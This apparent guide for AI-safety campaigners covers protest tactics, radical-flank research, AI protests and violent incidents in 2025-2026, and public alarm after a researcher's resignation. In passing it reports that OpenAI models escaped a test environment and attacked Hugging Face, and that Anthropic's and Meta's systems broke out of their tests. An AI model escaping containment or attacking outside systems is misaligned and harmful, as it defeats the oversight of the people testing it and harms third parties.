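In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate one. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as damaging property, but not when it only had radical aims. The moderate group was always described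 the same way, but participants saw it as less extreme and identified with it more when it appeared alongside a group that used radical tactics.

The best-known test outside the laboratory followed a British campaign against new oil and gas licences. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25 motorway around London and stopped traffic on four days. Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 1,415 people shortly before the protests and again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it tended to rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies didn't clearly change.

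A rise of 2.6 points is small, and there was no comparison group because everyone in the country could hear about the protests. An annual United Nations climate summit took place the same week and may also have reminded people of climate change. Rogers was one of the researchers, and her organisation advises movements on protest. However, the finding fits the experiments by Simpson and colleagues.

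Support for a moderate group can rise even when most people dislike a disruptive one, because people can support a cause without approving of the disruption. A driver stuck on the M25 because of a Just Stop Oil protest may be furious with the protesters but still hear about oil on the radio and decide that something should be done. She is unlikely to join Just Stop Oil, which nearly two-thirds of Britons viewed unfavourably in a 2023 YouGov poll, but she can support Friends of the Earth. Ministers can likewise choose to meet the moderate groups. Transformer gives the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the group and it admitted that it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with giving more moderate groups an opening.

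The disruptive group itself usually loses support. In six experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that people were less willing to support a movement whose members blocked traffic or damaged property, partly because they felt they had less in common with such protesters. If a town's only AI group is disruptive, there is no moderate group to benefit from the disruption.

AI groups are also less well known than Friends of the Earth, which had campaigned in Britain for half a century and was unlikely to be confused with Just Stop Oil. Few people have heard of any AI group, and a casual reader might think Stop AI and PauseAI are the same organisation. If the public can't tell them apart, PauseAI won't look reasonable by contrast, and it may get blamed for whatever Stop AI does.

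### When Extinction Rebellion stopped blocking roads

Extinction Rebellion became known for mass disruption. In a New Year statement for 2023 headed "We Quit", it said that emissions were still rising and that it would temporarily stop using public disruption as its main tactic. It promised to put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". The government had been giving the police wider powers against disruptive protest, and many sympathisers had never been willing to risk a criminal record.

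The result was the Big One, four days of legal protest around Parliament in April 2023. More than 200 organisations supported it, and the organisers worked with the London Marathon to keep the runners' route clear. They had hoped for 100,000 people and claimed about 60,000 on the busiest day. The government ignored their deadline for opening talks. The change to legal protest seems to have brought in allies and reduced arrests, but it didn't win a concession. The roadblocks hadn't won one lately either. This was only one attempt, and nobody knows how a fifth year of disruption would have gone.

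Just Stop Oil kept disrupting, and in 2024 a judge sentenced five people to between four and five years in prison for planning its M25 protests. The Court of Appeal later shortened the terms. In March 2025, the group announced that it would stop its disruptive protests, saying it had won because the new Labour government had ruled out new oil and gas licences. Labour might well have adopted that policy without the protests.

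### AI protests since 2025

Nearly all disruptive protests against AI companies so far have been very small. In February 2025, police arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of an OpenAI office in San Francisco, according to WIRED's report *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. That autumn, a handful of people in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. In London, Michael Trazzi asked Google DeepMind to say publicly that it would halt development of its most advanced models if the other leading companies did the same.

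Trazzi had been to a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He told Transformer that a company feels pressure when people come "every day" and are "actually being annoying". His demand was well chosen, because one person could grant it with a sentence and it didn't require DeepMind to act alone. A few months later, PauseAI (2026) noted in a press release that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said he would support a pause in principle. There is no evidence that the hunger strike influenced him, and supporting a pause in principle wouldn't require DeepMind to do anything until its rivals agree.

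In November 2025, someone working on the defence of Stop AI's arrested members walked on stage during a public interview and served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena. Goldman (2026) recounts in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the stunt made national news. In December, Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

The marches have been larger and legal. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led people past the London offices of several AI companies. PauseAI wanted the companies' chief executives to publicly back a pause, while Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers over AI. PauseAI put the crowd at more than 300. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards.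 In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer described marching with "thousands of other people", which no other count supports.

The autumn protests followed September's warnings about extinction. On Tuesday 20 October, a new American organisation called Irreplaceable held a walkout. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had founded it in August to press for federal AI laws. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. The protesters wanted a freeze on development so that Congress and the public could set rules. Fifty small rallies give fifty local newspapers a story with a local name in it, even if two dozen people won't worry OpenAI. A walkout on a working day also shows a little more commitment than a Saturday march.

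On 21 November, PauseAI marched from the BBC's headquarters in London to Downing Street. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reports that hundreds of people took part. In *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, on a small AI news site, Mills (2026) puts the number at around 1,000 and says PauseAI called it the group's largest rally so far. Both could be true, since "hundreds" is vague, but the higher figure needs a better source.

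The two accounts also differ on what the marchers wanted. Mills describes a call for a moratorium on advanced AI, while Anadolu Ajansı mentions only stricter regulation. If PauseAI wanted Anadolu's readers to learn that it was asking for a pause, its speakers and banners didn't get that across. The timing was also unlucky, because the march took place two days after the House of Commons debate on advanced AI scheduled for 19 November, too late for any MP to mention it there.

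Pull the Plug, supported by Extinction Rebellion, followed the same route on 5 December with giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills and Royle (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, both put the crowd in the hundreds, and police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon. Royle's account, for the newspaper Socialist Worker, shows a broad alliance. A group of 35 had come by coach from north Devon to oppose a data centre, a speaker from east London was fighting another one on Brick Lane, and a student spoke about graduating into unemployment.

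An alliance like this brings more people, but a minister watching might have concluded that the marchers wanted several different things. The Belgian experiment suggests that this weakens the signal. Marchers with different concerns can still agree on one sentence for the front banner. In February, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, tried something similar by telling the crowd that people with quite different worries had all reached the same conclusion, which was to slow down.

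All of these crowds were tiny compared with those at climate protests. One explanation, from Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, is that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If organisers exaggerate a small crowd, journalists may distrust them next time. To avoid this, two volunteers can stand at a narrow point on the route, each count everyone who passes, and publish both totals.

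### Threats and violence

Two incidents in San Francisco have connected fear of AI with violence or the threat of it.

The first was on 21 November 2025, when Goldman reports that callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, aged 27, had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". OpenAI told employees to stay inside, and later to take off their badges when they left and avoid clothes with its logo. No attack followed. Kirchner had founded Stop AI with Reichstadter in 2024. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing in mid-April 2026.

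The second was an actual attack. At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors say he had come to kill Altman and was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). California charged him with crimes including attempted murder, and federal prosecutors brought explosives and firearms charges.

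He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported that a judge granted a request for a mental health evaluation in May, and that his parents said he had recently begun to have mental health problems and had never harmed anyone. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had set a date for a preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

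His known links to AI groups are slight. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says that none explicitly called for violence and that one was flagged as ambiguous. In December 2025, he wrote there that "it's time to actually act". He also joined Stop AI's public forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he was told yes, several months before the attack, and never posted again. Both groups say he was never a member. They have an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him, but no public evidence contradicts their accounts.

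Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute. The critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks condemnation isn't enough. She argues that telling young, anxious people that extinction is imminent can radicalise some of them even if nobody mentions violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame such acts on the groups' mere existence. He thinks that ignoring people's concerns can also lead to resentment and, in a few cases, violence.

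One attack can't settle that argument, particularly when the accused man's mental health is in question. Weiss-Blatt's concern still has practical relevance for people who write campaign messages. Someone who believes that everyone will die soon and that letters, votes and marches are useless has only conscience and fear of prison as reasons to prefer lawful methods. Those methods are useful often enough that no campaign needs to encourage the belief that they are useless. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, similarly told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". That is plausible, though nobody seems to have tested it.

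PauseAI's precautions include vetting volunteers, closely controlling its messages and forbidding members to break the law. Elmore says she expelled Kirchner and Reichstadter because they wanted to break it. Expelling them protected PauseAI's reputation but ended whatever influence cautious colleagues had over them, and the two men then started Stop AI, a group with fewer limits. Stop AI says it removed both of them in 2025.

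Stop AI's forum rule has a similar weakness. The moderator gave the right answer and the forum stayed free of violent talk, but a stranger who may have been considering violence went quiet, and nobody had a reason to follow up with him. Most people who ask such a question are probably curious or making a bad joke, so calling the police every time would be absurd. A moderator can instead reply privately, ask what prompted the question and tell a colleague. If the answer names a target, a weapon or a date, the moderator should tell the police the same day. People did roughly this in November 2025, when they feared what Kirchner might do and called the police.

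### Choosing a protest

Suppose Senator Diaz voted against the testing bill, the bill failed, and its sponsor plans to reintroduce it next year. The local group now has 40 active members. One of them, angry after months of letter-writing, proposes chaining the doors of Diaz's district office.

A blockade would make the local news, but the coverage would focus on the blocked doors, and the volunteers who hope to meet Diaz in the new year would first have to explain the blockade to her staff. The district has no better-known moderate AI group to benefit from the contrast. This group is asking Diaz to reconsider one vote, and she can do that more easily if it hasn't just locked her staff in.

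The 40 members could instead stand outside Diaz's next public meeting with one banner that names the bill. Forty people is a lot in that setting. If a nurse and a teacher speak for the group, and everyone there lives in the district, Diaz will have seen all four of Tilly's signals before she goes in. Commitment will be the weakest of the four unless the members turn out in the rain. Ruth can tell the local paper a week ahead and take the names of passers-by who stop to talk.

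The case for disruption is stronger when the target is a company that has refused every meeting and has no voters to answer to. Even then, the action should disrupt the company, not commuters, and must let ambulances through. Nobody should feel pushed into an arrest that could make them lose a job or a visa, and everyone taking part needs a lawyer's advice beforehand. A hunger striker needs a doctor and a demand that somebody could meet. A group that wants to keep lobbying should leave such actions to a separate organisation with a clearly different name.

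A group planning a protest should also prepare for violence by someone else. In April, Elmore flew to Washington for a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, reporters were asking her about an attack on Altman's house. A group can agree in advance on a short statement condemning violence and on who will give it, preferably when it sets the date of the march.

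## Acting when public fear surges

Campaign groups can't schedule a surge in public fear the way they schedule a march. In September 2026, one researcher's resignation brought the possibility of human extinction to the attention of tens of millions of people within days, and AI groups had to decide what to ask of them.

### The resignation and the response

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In seven posts, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the announcement's views at 169 million by 13 September. X can count the same person more than once, so fewer people than that saw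 it.

Several of Coxon's former colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science who put the odds of extinction above 10%, also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to keep superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but published a plan to keep building AI.

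Some people suspected a marketing stunt because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had a stake in OpenAI.

Members of Congress reacted before a letter-writing campaign could have reached them. By the next afternoon, Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for senators of both parties (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). Within three days, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Four House Democrats then circulated a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to recall the House and keep it in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards (Solender, *Scoop*, 2026).

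Later that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Reason magazine argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that the bill would also make existing systems illegal.

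### Why earlier warnings drew less attention

Coxon's argument was hardly new. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his post with earlier ones. Jan Leike complained when he left OpenAI in May 2024 that safety had come second to "shiny products", and his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma warned that the world was in peril when he left Anthropic in February 2026, and his post got about a million views in two days.

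Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. Opposition first reached a majority in February and March 2026, so many of Coxon's readers already resented the industry. They had also seen alarming news over the summer. OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic's and Meta's systems had broken out of their own tests.

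These explanations don't easily account for one of Lichtenberg's own examples. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter came after opinion on data centres had turned and after the OpenAI escape, yet it drew much less attention. "Deliberately pacing" is a phrase for policy specialists, whereas Coxon wrote about being killed, and he had given up a job and money to do it. Hubinger's post then gave journalists a second story with a number in it. Axios suggests that researchers use such numbers to express uncertainty, while the public heard 10% as they would from an aircraft manufacturer's head of safety.

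Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg cites the *availability cascade*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and a minor accident, such as who shares a post first, can start it. The 169 million views are therefore not evidence that Coxon was right, and campaigners can't count on producing another surge by copying his wording.

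### What people did with their alarm

It is hard to tell how many of the people who saw the post acted on it, because the main AI groups don't seem to have published sign-ups, messages or donations for September alone. ControlAI had counted more than 195,000 messages to American officials by about June, but it updates that running total only now and then, so outsiders can't tell whether, or by how much, messages rose in September.

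Three petitions on Resistbot, a service that sends users' messages to their representatives, are a small sample, but they drew few signatures. *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, which cited Coxon's post, started on 10 September and had 233 signatures six days later. *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, which supported the Sanders and Casar bill, had 135 in early October. The largest, *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It’s Too Late*, had reached 1,394 by 19 October. Compared with 169 million views, that is about eight signatures per million. The comparison is unfair because many viewers weren't American and most never saw a petition, but even a hundred times as many signatures would have been a tiny share.

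Attendance at marches also shows little sign of a jump. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* had projected 600 marchers by October 2026 from the group's claimed rate of growth. The November march in London drew somewhere between "hundreds" and 1,000, roughly in line with that projection.

Political funds had more money than in any earlier AI campaign, though not necessarily because of Coxon. By mid-October, funds that favour AI safeguards had become a major force, while Leading the Future reported no new donations from July to September (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). Most of that quarter had passed before the resignation.

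Little of the money seems to have reached local organising. On 25 November, in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) described grassroots groups as very underfunded and said that more money would be useful within weeks. Gates founded one of these groups and so has an interest in attracting donations, but would probably not have made this appeal if large donations had been arriving since September.

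Meetings are the only channel the surge obviously affected, and most of those on record were between prominent people. On 15 September, the left-wing Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon came together at a summit in Washington. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, took this as a sign that AI was disrupting the usual alliances. It is much less clear how many ordinary constituents got meetings they wouldn't have got in August.

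### What remained by December

Congress had passed no AI safety law by mid-November, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was still a bill in December. On 18 November, ethanelasky (2026) listed half a dozen other pending bills in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*. Nearly all were more modest, and ethanelasky thought Congress might pass a bipartisan one in its next session. That month, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the new Congress. This ban was closer to the demand in the 1,394-signature petition than to his own bill.

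The executive branch also acted in October, when a body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting, commissioned a report on the risks and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way of reporting incidents. The summer's escapes are as plausible a cause of these steps as Coxon's post.

AI still mattered to voters on 3 November. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters could choose several such factors, unlike in the polls that asked for a single top issue, and the question combined superintelligence with electricity bills. Local results suggest that electricity bills mattered more, as 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry.

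Two of the funds that opposed industry-friendly candidates targeted 11 in total, and all 11 lost. As with Fairshake's record in 2024, these results are weak evidence of how much the spending achieved.

### Two theories of public attention

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described the *issue-attention cycle* that such alarms usually follow. Experts worry about a problem for years while the public ignores it. Then some event alarms everyone, and people feel confident that society can fix the problem quickly. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, others get bored, and others find the subject too frightening to think about. Finally, the problem gets less attention than at the peak but more than before the alarm, and any agencies or laws created in the meantime keep working.

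The early stages of Downs's cycle fit September well. Representative Greg Landsman, a Democrat, showed the confidence of the second stage when he told Solender that AI regulation was "so straightforward", unlike the national debt, which would take decades to fix. But the drawbacks of regulation came up the same week, when Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsors an AI safety bill, wrote that "we need AI to flourish". It is too early to say whether interest will decline as Downs expected, because he was thinking of cycles that last for years. Pew's mid-October survey found the public more worried than before.

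He also thought an issue was most likely to fade if most people didn't suffer from it in daily life. If he was right, worry about extinction should fade sooner than anger about data centres.

Mark and Paul Engler, two writers on social movements, focus more on what organisers can do with public alarm. In *This Is an Uprising* (2016), they use the phrase *moment of the whirlwind* for a time when a dramatic event draws in far more people than any group recruited. The phrase comes from Nicholas von Hoffman, a community organiser in Chicago. In 1961, after a meeting with civil rights activists drew an unexpectedly large crowd, he told his boss, Saul Alinsky, that they should set aside their usual slow methods and guide the movement that was forming. The Englers argue that skilled groups can prolong such a moment, or create one, by staging dramatic protests.

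The climate surge of 2018 and 2019 fits this description better than September 2026 does. It began with Greta Thunberg's strike and an October 2018 United Nations scientific report on what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C. Activists then made news themselves. A week after the US midterms, Sunrise members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House. In April 2019, Extinction Rebellion blocked parts of London for more than a week, and police arrested over a thousand people. By September, organisers claimed more than seven million strikers worldwide in a single week. The AI surge had a comparable online audience, but people mostly watched without taking part.

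The theory is hard to test, because writers apply the name after the crowds have arrived. Nobody calls Sharma's resignation a whirlwind that failed.

Public attention to climate change also rose again after falling, which doesn't fit Downs's single rise and fall. It dropped during the pandemic, but in November 2021, when Britain hosted a climate summit, 40% of Britons named the environment as one of the country's biggest issues, the highest share Ipsos had recorded. An AI group that misses one surge in public concern may well get another.

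### Did groups need to be ready beforehand?

Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI argue that a movement has to build the capacity to use a surge in public fear in advance, because once the surge begins it is too late to train people to answer emails.

Nuclear power offers a suggestive comparison. In 1966, a reactor near Detroit partly melted down, and the public hardly noticed. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did the same in 1979, tens of thousands of people marched on Washington within six weeks. A national movement against nuclear power had formed between the two accidents, with local groups that could hire buses for protesters. However, the second accident also prompted well over 100,000 people to leave their homes, which would have made news even without a movement.

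In September 2026, groups and politicians who already had a proposal were the quickest to use the attention. *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated 31 July, from the American consumer group Public Citizen, had asked Congress to investigate the Hugging Face attack. When Coxon resigned, Public Citizen could respond within two days with its existing demand for binding federal rules instead of voluntary promises. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a way for humans to shut AI systems down. According to Lieu's office, ControlAI and several other groups had backed the bill when he introduced it in the summer.

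In Britain, Alex Sobel introduced his bill hours before Coxon posted. ControlAI already had a long list of supporters in Parliament when MPs and peers endorsed the bill that week.

Fridays for Future and Sunrise grew quickly without much preparation, but both later lost many of the people who had joined. The claim that preparation matters therefore seems more convincing about keeping newcomers than about attracting them. PauseAI also benefits from this claim, because it needs donors in quiet months.

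PauseAI's own preparations had gaps. It had more applicants than it could take in even before September. It had also publicly withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, and readers argued over the split in the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Americans searching for "PauseAI" that week would have found two groups with nearly the same name and no working partnership.

Three other explanations of what happened in the autumn give the groups less credit. The simplest is that insiders were responsible. No campaign persuaded Coxon to resign, as far as anyone knows, and Sanders called his briefing within a day. Campaigners deserve some credit for the bills that politicians then promoted, but probably not for the politicians' sudden interest.

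The legislative calendar also matters. When Coxon posted, the House had only four working days left before the election and wasn't due back until 9 November. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said only one bill stood a chance before 2027, a draft by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Extra calls in September 2026 therefore had no vote to influence. In July 2025, by contrast, PauseAI volunteers and others phoned senators about a ten-year ban on state AI laws just before the Senate voted on it. The ban lost 99 to 1.

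The House's schedule partly reflects what Republican leaders thought mattered. Johnson could have brought the House back, but instead he planned a vote that month on data centres and energy costs. Congress can act quickly after a shock, as when it passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Finally, the alarm may have hardened party divisions. By 17 September, the conservative Washington Examiner had reported that allies of Anthropic funded the groups behind the warnings (Crozier, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, 2026). Trump soon declared full speed ahead on AI (Oliphant, *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, 2026). Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described Republicans in Congress dismissing the warnings as a money grab. Democrats promised to act if they won the majority,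 which made AI safety sound like a reason to vote for them.

However, Cruz took the warnings seriously, Thune leads the Senate's Republicans, and most Republican voters also think AI is moving too fast. Many of the dismissive Republicans were probably already dismissive in August, yet in mid-November ethanelasky still described the pending bills as less polarised than most. The party divide looks like a danger for next year, but a weak explanation of why nothing passed this autumn.

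Britain's climate law suggests how these explanations can fit together. Ministers asked their official climate advisers in October 2018 whether to adopt a net zero target, before Extinction Rebellion began blocking bridges. The advisers recommended the target on 2 May 2019, the day after the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and it became law in June. The protests may have made the decision easier, but they came when experts had an answer ready and Parliament had time to vote on it.

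### The first day, week and month

Suppose another insider's warning spreads in October, and by the next morning 400 people nearby have signed up on the local group's website. Senator Diaz's legislature does not meet again until January, when the testing bill she voted against comes back.

On the first day, the group needs to find out exactly what the insider said, which is easy to get wrong. Mariah's petition says Coxon warned about the end of the decade, "citing a >10% chance of human extinction", but the 10% figure seems to have come from Hubinger, who was talking about the next ten years. Nobody intended to mislead, but an aide who checks the quotation has a reason to ignore the rest of the petition.

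The group also has to choose one request that someone can grant while the legislature is away. "Regulate AI now" isn't such a request, because any office can reply that it takes AI seriously. Neither is a list like the one in the 135-signature petition, which named two bills but also asked about data centres' water use and Trump's dealings with China. A message to the 400 might read:

> You may have seen this week's warning from a researcher who resigned. He says people in his company think AI could kill us, and some of his colleagues agree. Other experts disagree, and nobody can measure the odds. In January, our state senate will take up a bill to test the most powerful AI systems. Senator Diaz voted against it last time. If you live in her district, please phone her office this week and ask whether she will meet constituents to discuss it. Then come to the library at 7pm on Thursday to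 help us prepare. The bill may need more than one attempt.

The last sentence will put off a few volunteers who want a quick victory. But people who join because someone promised a law by Christmas will have less reason to believe the group's next message if it doesn't pass.

The first week is mostly phone calls. At ten minutes each, 400 calls take about 67 hours, which is under two hours for each of the group's 40 active members. In a group of five, each member would need more than 13 hours, so a group that small should phone people in Diaz's district first and send the others a written invitation. Somebody also needs to have a short, true answer ready for "Who pays for you?", because the Examiner's story shows how soon that question comes up.

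Within a month, the group should tell everyone who phoned what Diaz's office said, and give the people who came to the library something to do before the January session, such as finding a lawyer or an AI researcher to read the bill. ethanelasky heard that one draft in Washington might stop METR and Apollo, two nonprofits that test AI models, from becoming licensed evaluators, which few of the people phoning Congress to demand safety tests would have known to ask about.

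A group can also take its demands directly to voters through referendums. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) uses the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as a guide for AI campaigners. That movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons, and in 1982 it put the question to voters in several states, most of which approved it. The House passed a version the next year, but it was non-binding, and the two countries never agreed to a freeze. Still, the referendums gave volunteers something to win while Congress hesitated, and the 41 data centre measures suggest that local voters would turn out for such votes again.

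## Protecting participants from despair and burnout

The volunteers who phone 400 newcomers in a week will still need energy in January, when the bill comes back. Many joined because they were frightened. Campaigners often tell frightened people that action is the best cure for anxiety, but a group should know whether this is true before promising it.

### Whether taking part relieves distress

Researchers who recommend activism for anxious people often cite *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 284 students at American universities in late 2020. The survey measured climate anxiety with the Clayton and Karazsia scale, recorded activism and private habits such as recycling, and scored depression symptoms from 0 to 24.

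Students with more climate anxiety tended to be more depressed, but this link was weaker among activists. Each extra point on the part of the anxiety scale about thoughts and emotions was associated with 3.3 more points of depression among students who did little activism, compared with 0.9 among those who did a lot, and the smaller figure could have been due to chance. Private habits didn't weaken the link.

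This result is fragile because it was the only one of eight similar tests by Schwartz and her colleagues to reach statistical significance (p = 0.037). Even if neither kind of action had any effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. The weakening also explained only 1.3% of the variation in depression. Activism had no detectable effect on the link between climate anxiety and symptoms of general anxiety, although campaigners usually promise relief from anxiety.

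The survey also can't show which came first. Depression makes it hard to go to meetings, so the students who coped worst may have been the least able to take part. One distressed student wanted a climate group to join but found it hard to meet anyone during the pandemic.

A randomised trial avoids that problem, though the best-known one tested short videos rather than activism. In *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, Benoit, Lowe and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,039 Americans aged 14 to 18 to watch one of three "selfie" videos, each under two minutes long. In one, a 16-year-old actor described getting her mayor to add bike lanes. In another she said that nobody cared, and in the third she talked about a favourite book.

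The bike-lane video made teenagers feel more hopeful and more able to help, on two simple 100-point ratings. It didn't reduce their climate anxiety compared with the book video or make them more likely to say they would act. On the longer hope questionnaire, which was the trial's main measure, the defeatist video did about as well as the hopeful one, which is hard to explain. The anxiety result is less surprising, because the scale measures how often people have trouble sleeping or working, and the session took about nine minutes. The teenagers only watched someone else describe taking action, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens to people who join a campaign.

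In *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action*, Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 people aged 16 to 35 in Britain three times over a year. At the start, 151 were environmental activists or volunteers and 90 were not. The table shows how the activists and volunteers later differed from the others, after allowing for where each person started. Each row uses its own scale, so the differences can't be compared between rows.

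| Outcome | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 5.6 points higher | 2.2 points higher |
| General psychological distress | 3.7 points lower | No clear difference |
| Distress about climate change | 5.4 points higher | No clear difference |
| Disruption of daily life by that distress | No clear difference | 5.5 points lower |
| Feeling connected to others | 6.4 points higher | No clear difference |
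| Hope about climate change | 11.1 points higher | No clear difference |

Taken together, activists and volunteers felt better in general but worse about the climate, at least for the first six months. The rise in climate distress came from the activists, not from the volunteers, who did more local work such as improving a particular place. Thompson and colleagues point out that the six-month survey took place in the summer of what was then the hottest year on record, when some British activists were facing long prison sentences, so the rise may not be typical.

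Everyone in the active group had joined before the study began, so nobody knows how they felt beforehand. Only 127 of the 241 people answered the last survey. The researchers adjusted for dropout using only what they knew about people at the start. If some activists burned out during the study and stopped responding, the final results would look better than they should.

### Relief, tolerance and purpose

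"Feeling better" can mean several things. *Relief* is feeling less distress. *Tolerance* is being as upset as before but still able to sleep, work and see friends. *Purpose* is feeling that what one does is worthwhile, which can make people glad they joined even if they are more worried than before.

After six months, the British activists seemed to have a greater sense of purpose but no less climate distress. After a year, the distress disrupted their lives less, although it was not clearly lower, which suggests they had come to tolerate it better. The friendships they made seem to have helped more with purpose than with distress. People who felt more connected at six months tended to have higher wellbeing at the end of the year but also more climate distress, perhaps because their new friends talked about the climate so often.

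Other surveys are less encouraging. *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* found that the people most engaged in environmental activism were more confident that they and others could help, but also had more worry and poorer mental health than less engaged people. *Disrupting the Climate Distress Cascade* (Sharma, Takaro and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that Canadians who did more for the environment worried more about climate change. Both surveys questioned people only once.

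Recruiters can therefore truthfully say that many people find friends and a sense of purpose in a campaign, but they shouldn't promise that joining will calm people down. They should also accept a refusal. *Climate distress and social identity* (Williams, 2023), a clinical psychologist's argument about how to treat people distressed by climate change, warns against giving them even more responsibility when they often do more than their share already.

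### How burnout develops

*Burnout* is exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of futility that lead people to withdraw from work or activism. It builds up over months or years, so being tired for a few days after a march isn't burnout. Driscoll (2020) distinguishes it from dropping out by choice, as a volunteer might after having a baby. Someone who burns out can't go on even if she wants to.

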